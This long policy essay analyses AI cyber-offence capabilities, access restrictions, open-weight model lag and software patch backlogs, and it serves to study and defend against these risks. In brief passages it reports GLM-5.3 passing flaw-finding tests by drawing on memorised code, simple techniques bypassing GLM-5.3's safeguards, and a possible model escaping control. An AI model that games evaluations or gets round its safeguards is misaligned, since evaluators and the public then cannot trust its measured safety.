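Widening access to reach small defenders makes it harder to keep attackers out, because each new member is another possible source of leaks. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation independently has a 1% chance per year of exposing its access through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. With 50 members, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With 200 it is about 87%, and with the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic has in mind it is practically certain.

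A leaked account does less damage than a leaked model because members use the models on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Anthropic can close an account that someone is misusing, whereas nobody could recall Meta's Llama once it was on the open internet. This protection works only if Anthropic notices the misuse. It requires most members to let it keep records of their activity, but for now it exempts some organisations that already had permission to use its models without such records. It plans to let eligible companies store the records on systems they control.

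Careful vetting also cannot stop another developer from building a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, which would end its head start between December 2026 and June 2027. Ee and Kraprayoon add that rivals can train models on a leading model's answers, which is very hard to prevent. Adler worries that because safety practices are voluntary, a less cautious developer can release what a careful one holds back. He wants compulsory testing, perhaps with a minimum period before release, and international agreements to extend safe practices to every relevant developer. A reliable delay may therefore need some of the same laws and treaties as a slowdown.

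### Companies choose whom to protect

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic decided who got it, and has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Decoder observed that the company was in effect selling protection against the threat it was publicising. OpenAI also regards cyber defence as an important source of revenue, according to Fortune. Both companies therefore have a reason to serve many customers, but less reason to serve those who cannot pay. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that restricted access also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model is as dangerous as its developer claims.

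While access is scarce, someone has to choose who gets it, and a developer can act faster than a legislature. Published tiers are better than private lobbying because applicants can at least see what kinds of organisation qualify. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually run such projects. Anthropic instead reviews each applicant for its most permissive tier with the US government, which in June had ordered the suspension of all access to two of the company's models. Government involvement makes the decision less purely commercial, but it gives foreign organisations little assurance. An electricity company in a country on poor terms with the United States could meet every technical requirement and still be refused.

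## The case for wide access and faster defence without a slowdown

Some security specialists would drop most of this vetting. They expect attackers to get capable models whatever developers do, so they would give the best tools to as many defenders as possible and concentrate on fixing weaknesses faster. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) made this case in July in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He argues that attackers and defenders can use the same models, so what matters is who adopts a new capability, how they use it and how fast.

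### Whether defenders would win an open race

Saxe thinks defenders start with several advantages. They far outnumber attackers and have far more of the processors that run AI models. They control the software and networks under attack, so they can check a program before any attacker sees it. They also have more to gain from AI. According to Saxe, a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation by traditional methods, so AI adds little to what it can do. Because defenders are losing, they have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly.

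The argument about skilled teams doesn't cover novices, whom many supporters of restriction worry about more. If a model raised the number of capable attackers from 1,000 to 10,000, it would matter little that the original 1,000 had hardly improved. Having many defenders also helps less than it seems to, because a bank's security staff don't protect hospitals.

Saxe's other main argument is that restriction can achieve little. He says open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are only a few months behind closed ones. Attackers have good reason to prefer open-weight models, because companies that run closed models watch for misuse and can cut users off. He concludes that developers should offer their strongest cyber capabilities widely, but with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, whose title refers to a Chinese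 open-weight model, he accepts that attackers would sometimes get access to closed models too.

Others share his doubts about restriction. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought offensive AI could be kept in benign hands. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is closer to Toner's view, and treats the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare.

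In the hospital example, if wide access removed the eight-month buffer entirely, the shortfall would grow from 22 months to 30. Wide access would make up for this only if it also cut the hospitals' building time from 36 months to 28 or less. Saxe would reply that monitoring preserves some of the buffer, but he concedes that security companies don't yet sell products that multiply defenders' labour in all the ways the models could.

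He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, mainly for a different reason. He fears that most AI in democratic countries could end up running on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls and that have permission to run commands on important servers. He admits that American releases would help some attackers, but thinks the Chinese risk is much greater. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* adds that nobody drawing up a list of approved organisations can predict which organisations attackers will target next. For most countries, open models may be the only realistic basis for defence in the near term.

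### Baloo and the cryptography controls

Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and head of security at the security company Aisle, argues that restrictions on access hurt defenders more than attackers. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she first presents the best case for restrictions, which is that they can slow the spread of expertise and reduce the number of people able to carry out sophisticated attacks. But she objects that defenders need the same expertise, because they have to understand how an attack works to judge how serious a flaw is, repair it or investigate a break-in. Defenders are also short of time, staff and money, while attackers rarely have to wait for budget or procurement approval. A large company can make up for a missing tool by hiring people, but a small public agency usually can't.

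Baloo compares limits on AI with the export controls on cryptography in the 1990s, when the US government restricted foreign sales of software with strong encryption. She says the controls mainly delayed defenders, but doesn't estimate by how much. She also recalls that security specialists had to keep their tools off the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates countries' export rules for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses.

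The comparison only partly supports her. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so restricting it did little to stop anyone from breaking into computers, whereas a model that finds flaws is directly useful for breaking in. Programmers abroad could also write encryption software from published mathematics, but building a frontier model takes an enormous computing cluster. A restriction on AI might therefore hold for longer, at least until costs fall as Toner describes.

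Baloo would judge each restriction by whether the total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage to attackers. US officials ask a similar question when deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for their own use. The answer could differ between models. Baloo thinks attackers have the momentum today, although defenders should gain more over five years. Someone who favours a short delay could accept both judgements and conclude that defenders need protection in the meantime. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) call offensive AI "essential defensive infrastructure", but they want defenders to master it in controlled settings before adversaries do, which is closer to Project Glasswing than to general release.

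### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a broader programme. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, called it "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants people to speed up the technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, and to do so without giving more power to a central authority. He favours technologies of four kinds:

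- physical infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, such as satellite internet
- protection against disease, including far-UVC, air filters, cheap tests, wastewater monitoring and vaccines that local manufacturers can make from open designs
- computer security, such as protected chips in phones, hardened operating systems, and browsers that keep a faulty program away from the user's files
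- tools against misinformation, such as Community Notes, which adds a correction to a social media post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

Most of these defences protect people without anyone having to identify the attacker first. An air filter works against both natural and engineered germs, and is of little use for causing an outbreak. Buterin also makes a political argument that when attack is easy, people turn to a powerful protector, who may stay in power permanently. His counterexample is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and helped it survive while leaving much of its power to local governments. Similarly, a country that can make vaccines quickly has less need to police people who might spread a disease.

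Such technologies don't always attract investors. Buterin (2025) acknowledges in *d/acc* that avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models, and he wants better ways to fund projects that benefit everyone. Balvi, an organisation he has supported, pays for research on air quality, tests and vaccines on condition that the results are open source. Making AI models widely available would therefore not be enough for defensive acceleration, because someone must also choose and pay for particular defences.

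### Sensors, lamps and filters

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Buterin applied these ideas to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI soon far surpasses human ability. In its worse ending, an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. If the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second strongest could put "a bunch of sensors and lamps and filters in our buildings".

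He estimated that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, they reduce transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, roughly as with measles in a population without immunity, each would instead infect 15/18, or about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out.

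This result depends on nearly complete coverage. If a tenth of transmission happened where none of the measures applied, each case would still infect 15 × (0.1 + 0.9/18) = 2.25 people, and the disease would keep spreading. For a less contagious disease, with three infections per case at the start, the same gap would leave only 0.45 infections per case. Buterin's factors are rough guesses, and equipping that many buildings would take time even with the technology ready.

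Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly AI could deploy such countermeasures fast enough, but doubted that there would be one. By then the leading company might have absorbed its rivals, and an AI six months behind the strongest would probably lose to it. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson replied that a six-month gap seemed tolerable, because both an AI takeover and large building programmes would take years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. His question applies to today's models too, because being able to build a defence doesn't ensure that anyone will.

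### A temporary cut in computing power

Buterin doesn't oppose every slowdown. In the same reply, he wrote that superintelligent AI would be less risky in ten years than in three, and that he would not speed up frontier AI merely because the work was open source.

In January 2025, he had considered what rules he would support if AI risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away. He would start with liability, which makes people pay for the damage they cause. He suggested extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure their equipment. If he became convinced liability was not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment.

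Under one version of this plan, manufacturers would add a chip to industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every device or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its own army. Consumer computers would not need the chip.

This cut would be much more drastic than anything Amodei has proposed, though Buterin would use it only after clear warning signs. He called both measures stopgaps because he too expects laptops to match today's supercomputers, in about five years. Defensive technology would have to provide lasting protection. Saxe, by contrast, thinks that stopping the spread of capabilities would require more cooperation between the United States and China than they have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change.

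### Patches can be copied, vaccines cannot

The case for wide access is strongest in software, because a finished patch is very easy to copy. Buterin expects that developers with good enough AI will eventually find the flaws in critical software before they release it, leaving attackers little to discover. But that is some way off while repairs lag behind discovery, a lag that Aspen Digital also found in a review of the months since April.

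Biological defences have to be manufactured as well as designed. In *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat*, Feldman and Feldman (2025) nevertheless argue for "resilience, not restraint" in dealing with protein language models, which generate new proteins much as a chatbot generates text. Scientists already use these models to look for drugs, and shutting them down would weaken US defences. Feldman and Feldman want the United States to be able to design a countermeasure in days and manufacture it in weeks.

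They also explain why this would be hard. A treatment has to act on its target, be safe for patients and be suitable for mass production, and most AI-generated candidates fail at least one of these requirements. Much of the data on safety and effectiveness is private, scattered or missing. A successful design still needs trials, approval and a factory. They therefore call for standby factories, a faster emergency approval process and regular full-scale exercises. Wider access to AI could help with the design, but governments would have to organise and pay for most of the rest. Until they do, the case for resilience in biology doesn't show that going without restraint is safe.

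### Incidents in the second half of 2026

If Saxe is right, the number of incidents should not jump when a capability becomes public. Attackers would mostly use familiar methods more efficiently, while defenders would use the same models to fix weaknesses. He noted in July that AI tools for deceiving people had been available for a few years without transforming cybercrime. That is limited evidence about models that find software flaws, because writing a convincing fraudulent email never required as rare a skill as finding those flaws.

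The best later evidence is the annual review that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 3 November. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. Of these, 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports that the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks did not enable any new class of attack, and most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses.

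These findings fit Saxe's prediction, but they are a weak test of it. The NCSC's year ended less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and developers were still restricting their strongest cyber models. People who favour restriction would also have expected few new kinds of attack. Some uses of AI may also have gone undetected, since an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no record with the model's developer.

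ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. The NCSC has also seen Russian hackers adapt open-source models to their needs, which supports Saxe's claim that attackers already have capable tools. In late October, governments and companies rushed to install updates after AI helped uncover two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

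National totals could also hide differences in who is protected. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from defensive AI, while those with old technology and little money become more attractive targets. *The Dual-Use Gap* raises the same worry about volunteer maintainers and local governments, even if defensive AI improves faster than offensive AI.

A better test of Saxe's position will come when many developers have models as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic expected to happen by mid-2027. The position will be much stronger if repairs then speed up and serious incidents stay near their earlier trend, including at small organisations. If attacks through newly discovered flaws surge instead, that would suggest defenders had needed the extra months.

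## How long offensive capabilities take to spread

Researchers can estimate the adaptation buffer in software by giving open-weight and closed models the same tests. They take the best open-weight model of a given date, find the most recent closed model it matches, and count the months between the two. Epoch AI and CAISI (2026) have done this for general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimate the buffer for cyber capabilities alone. IFP relied on historical trends.

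| 2026 | Estimate by | Models and abilities compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 |
| May | Epoch AI | best open-weight models since January, overall | 4 |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 |
| August | IFP | Chinese and open-weight models, overall | about 8 |
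| October | Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers tested different things. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind overall, while AISI found it only five months behind on short hacking tasks. AISI used 70 of these tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others requiring ten years' experience in security. It also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind on the short tasks but almost seven on the long attack. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Still, open models may be worse at keeping to a plan, which a long attack requires in addition to finding flaws.

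The estimated lag also depends on the definition of catching up and the choice of index. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. Requiring a strictly higher score would increase its estimate from four months to six. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used another measure of general ability and estimated a lag of only 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

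Several of these estimates are probably too low. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, and according to *How far behind are open models*, such benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Release dates also leave out the time a company uses a closed model privately, so if it does so for three months before release, the buffer is three months longer than these estimates imply. Four to eight months is therefore a fair working range for software, and the upper half seems more likely for complete attacks. It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking, because AISI's estimate was 6–10 months for most of 2025 and has since fallen, while Epoch AI's has risen slightly from three months.

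### Whether Mythos-level models have spread

In August, IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model with Claude Mythos's capabilities widely by the end of 2026. On one measure, this happened within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to hold back its weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). At the end of September, Anthropic announced in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Realtid, *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

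Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of models without strong safeguards. Other measurements only partly support its conclusion. The US standards agency NIST, which includes CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry estimates a longer lag of six or seven months. That long before GLM-5.3's release was January or February, when Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview.

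The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with several dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, a record for an open-weight model in Irregular's tests. In similar but not identical assessments, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all twelve. Irregular also found that when GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source software, code it remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model might therefore do worse on private software it has never seen, although Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models.

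Evidence on other Chinese models is mixed. In June the security company 360 claimed that its tools rivalled Mythos, but Ofonagoro (2026), in *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic's Mythos*, found it unclear whether anyone abroad could verify this. In July, British and American evaluators tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 known browser flaws. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on 20 flaws on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The results were much closer in a later test by the company Vals, in which an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in two simulated networks, against 81% for OpenAI's restricted cyber model, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. DeepSeek's attacks cost $2–3 each.

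IFP's forecast therefore looks right for turning individual flaws into working attacks, though this ability may have spread slightly faster than forecast. For complete attacks on networks, the evidence is too mixed to say that open models have reached the level of Mythos Preview. Not everyone who can download such a model can run it at home, either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year, so the last stage of the spread, to home computers, may come some months after the first.

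### How fast cyber capabilities grow

A given lag is more worrying when capabilities grow quickly, because each new open model gives attackers a larger improvement. AISI measures this growth by how long the tasks that models can reliably complete would take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, and doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by almost 6.

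Other estimates fall between AISI's two figures. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024, and IFP gives roughly five months. Such trends can hide sudden jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the previous trend, about as long as the buffer.

Results on AISI's simulated networks show the change more concretely. In April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Today reported. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later and became the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network,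 Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The prediction was wrong. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken in on every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

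The test was still easier than attacking a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the NCSC did not regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the NCSC called the result a significant step up, six months after the Five Eyes agencies warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so if open-weight models lag by four to eight months, a comparable one would appear between January and May 2027.

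### Evidence on biology

Researchers are still trying to establish how much AI helps novices with laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the whole workflow, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group.

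With so few successes, the trial could not detect a moderate effect on the complete workflow. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 may have slightly reduced novices' chances on a typical task or more than doubled them, but most novices who used them still could not complete the whole workflow.

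The results of written tests are more alarming. Models matched PhD-level experts on AISI's open-ended questions in 2024 and later exceeded them by up to 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They also did better than experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But a novice who receives good advice still has to carry it out by hand, and the trial suggests this is a substantial obstacle. Repeating the trial with more participants and the best models of 2026 would be more informative than another benchmark.

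If AI does start to give novices substantial help, the buffer could be short in biology too. AISI warns against applying its cyber estimates to other capabilities, but general ability offers a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4, the model that prompted Adler's warning about biological weapons, scores 143 on Epoch AI's index, and several open-weight models released later in 2025 score between 145 and 147. Developers can leave virology out of a model's training, so models with equal general ability may not be equally dangerous. Still, if Anthropic was right to be cautious about Opus 4, the buffer for that level of help may already have ended.

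### When only the leaders slow down

Suppose followers are eight months behind the leaders, and a leading model will gain a dangerous capability six months from now. Without a slowdown, followers will have it at month 14. Now suppose the leaders work at half speed for a year. They make six months' progress in that time, so the capability first appears at month 12.

The length of the buffer then depends on how the followers make progress. If they do all their own research, they still reach the capability at month 14, and the buffer shrinks from eight months to two. If they can only copy the leaders, they reach it at month 20, and the buffer stays at eight months. The last column below applies these dates to the hospitals that need 36 months to replace their weakest systems.

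| | First appears | Reaches followers | Buffer | Hospitals' shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | month 6 | month 14 | 8 months | 22 months |
| Slowdown, independent followers | month 12 | month 14 | 2 months | 22 months |
| Slowdown, followers who only copy | month 12 | month 20 | 8 months | 16 months |

Real followers probably do some of both. Let D be the leaders' delay and c the share of that delay that passes on to the followers. If F and B are the warning time and buffer before the slowdown, then

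new buffer = B − (1 − c) × D

time until the capability is widely available = F + B + c × D.

With D = 6 and c = 0.5, the buffer is five months and followers reach the capability at month 17. Slowing the leaders by six months gives the hospitals three extra months.

Even when c is zero, a slowdown by the leaders has some value because it postpones the danger from someone stealing the first capable model, or from that model escaping control. In those cases the hospitals' gap falls from 30 months to 24. But defenders lose most of the time they have to use the new model before attackers get it. A programme like Glasswing would have two months instead of eight, and the six extra months of warning would come before the model existed.

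If the lag is only four months, as in Epoch AI's main estimate, independent followers would have the capability at month 10, two months before the slowed leaders. The first model with the capability might be one that anyone could download and easily strip of its safeguards.

It is hard to tell how much followers depend on copying, for example through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, which made it difficult to distil, yet GLM-5.3 came close to it on Anthropic's test within five months. This suggests that Z.ai made much of this progress independently, although it could have learned from other closed models, such as GPT-5.5, which became available to developers in April. Kimi K3 may have depended more on copying. It scored 32% on CAISI's exploit test, against an average of 76% for the leading American models, and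 The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason. Training on copied answers may teach a model common tasks better than the hardest ones.

IFP wants the US government to help companies prevent distillation. This would lengthen the buffer without slowing anyone's research, but like a slowdown by the leaders, it would have little effect on followers who do their own research. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to slow those followers. An agreement that included them could also slow them, if the parties could verify compliance.

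Preventing theft requires separate measures, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the capability without any research or distillation. IFP recommends that government agencies agree on security guidelines for weights and test them in a government facility. In the example, a slowdown would give the leaders six more months to adopt such measures before they had the dangerous model. If they didn't, a thief could have the model at month 12, before even the independent followers.

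## How long it takes to harden software and networks

The 36 months that hospitals needed in the earlier example is a hypothetical figure. Measured times for hardening software range from about two weeks, the average time to write one urgent fix, to more than a decade, the time some faulty code is likely to stay in use.

Devices can stay vulnerable after developers release a fix for a software flaw. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. It built a working attack that would have let a criminal forge the certificate that shows a banking site is genuine. Anthropic reported that wolfSSL's developers had released a fix by late May, but a router that contains wolfSSL stays exposed until it receives its own update.

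Finding such flaws is now the quickest stage. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects in a few months, and several Glasswing partners said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Checking them takes longer, and how long depends on the queue. Once a serious flaw reaches the maintainers, a fix takes two weeks on average. Organisations then take a median of 43 days to install a fix fully, according to CyberScoop's report on the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of security breaches. Very roughly, a flaw that someone checked and reported at once could be gone from a typical organisation's computers in 14 + 43 = 57 days. That is well within the four to eight months that open-weight models take to catch up, but few of the flaws Anthropic has found are being dealt with this quickly.

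### The queue behind Project Glasswing

By 22 May, Anthropic's scans had found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Specialists had checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of the same severity.

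Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the customary 90-day disclosure period. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic missed those fixes. And maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, so even Anthropic's fairly slow reporting added to the backlog.

These reasons can be checked against later figures. The table counts flaws of every severity, using the dashboard figures Anthropic gave in May and November.

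| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The 90 days have run out for everything that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. If all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have fixed 39% of them in more than five months. The true share is probably lower, since some of the patches must be for later reports. Silent fixes or duplicates among the 1,596 would raise it, and Anthropic did remove many duplicates from its totals in November. Even so, the early date of the May count explains only a small part of the shortage of patches. The two-week average is also less encouraging than it seems, because it can include only fixed flaws.

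Between May and November, maintainers released about 100 known patches a month, and the pace did not increase after late August. At that rate, the 4,458 flaws without a known patch would take nearly four years to fix, even if Anthropic reported no more. This estimate shows how overloaded maintainers are, but it is not a forecast, because they will judge some of the flaws harmless and leave them unpatched.

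Delays occur both before and after suspected flaws reach software maintainers. By November, about 28,000 suspected flaws had neither been reviewed by an outside firm nor sent straight to a maintainer. Maintainers had not responded to 1,452 of the reports they did receive. Some flaw-reporting programmes, including cURL's, have shut because of the backlog, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*.

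### Doubts about the figures

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and found it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the dangerous flaws. He suspected that something was wrong with the data, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, though he offered no measurements. If he is right about Mythos, the backlog of unpatched flaws is more dangerous than Anthropic suggests, because attackers could find the same flaws without waiting for a Mythos-class model to become widely available.

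Anthropic has since published much more, but outsiders have had trouble reconciling its figures. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic's dashboard then counted 421 patched flaws, while its itemised ledger showed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells its own vulnerability data. He also found more withdrawn and duplicate findings in the ledger than fixed ones, and questioned Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings it had checked were real. The withdrawals are weak evidence against that claim, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it is edited and replaced by a new one. But Garrity also pointed to cURL, where five findings from Mythos turned out to be three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one vulnerability.

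Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is harder to dismiss. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. Maintainers may underrate flaws in their own code, but they can judge more accurately than the model which parts an attacker can reach. The queue could therefore contain little more than half as many urgent flaws as Claude's ratings suggest. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, so some of the effort spent checking flaws is wasted when the queue is long.

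The cURL results are a real reason for doubt, since more than half of the reports its maintainer had analysed by early November still described no vulnerability. But cURL is one project, and across all projects, the outside firms that Anthropic engaged had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by then, according to Anthropic. That percentage includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it overstates how many need a new patch. Schneier's puzzle about the missing patches also looks less strange now than in June, because five more months of data fit the explanation that volunteers have too much to do.

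### Companies that own the code

Repair goes much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its code-scanning product, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers were then known to have fixed from Anthropic's own scans. The product ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview, so a better model cannot explain the difference. Anthropic says the main reason is that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for volunteers and go through private disclosure.

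The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic did not give the number of companies or the severity of the flaws, and a company can fix many small problems in the time it takes to fix one deep flaw in an encryption library. Mozilla's experience helps separate the possible causes because Firefox is open source but has paid engineers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. The slower projects seem to lack people with both the time and the authority to change the code, more than they lack tools.

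At the present pace, a six-month slowdown would allow time for about 600 more open-source patches, against a backlog of 4,458. Paying maintainers enough to double the pace would also produce an extra 600 in six months, without delaying any model, and the gain would continue afterwards.

Some money and staff are now going towards fixing flaws in open-source software. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers process reports, and said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches deployed. IBM and Red Hat have begun Project Lightwell, which aims to confirm and repair open-source flaws in large numbers. Its early adopters include Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Visa, according to ITPro's *IBM and Red Hat believe they have the answer*. These companies could have afforded the work anyway, but everyone who uses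 the code benefits if the repairs go back into the shared version.

### Installing the patches

Each new patch gives administrators more to install. By May, Palo Alto Networks had issued a release with over five times its usual number of patches, and Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing for some time.

Administrators were already falling behind on patching before Mythos Preview existed. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's 2026 figures cover incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. Among flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to have been used by attackers, the share that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to the 26% mentioned earlier, in a study of more than 13,000 organisations. The median organisation also faced about 50% more of these critical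 flaws, according to CIS.

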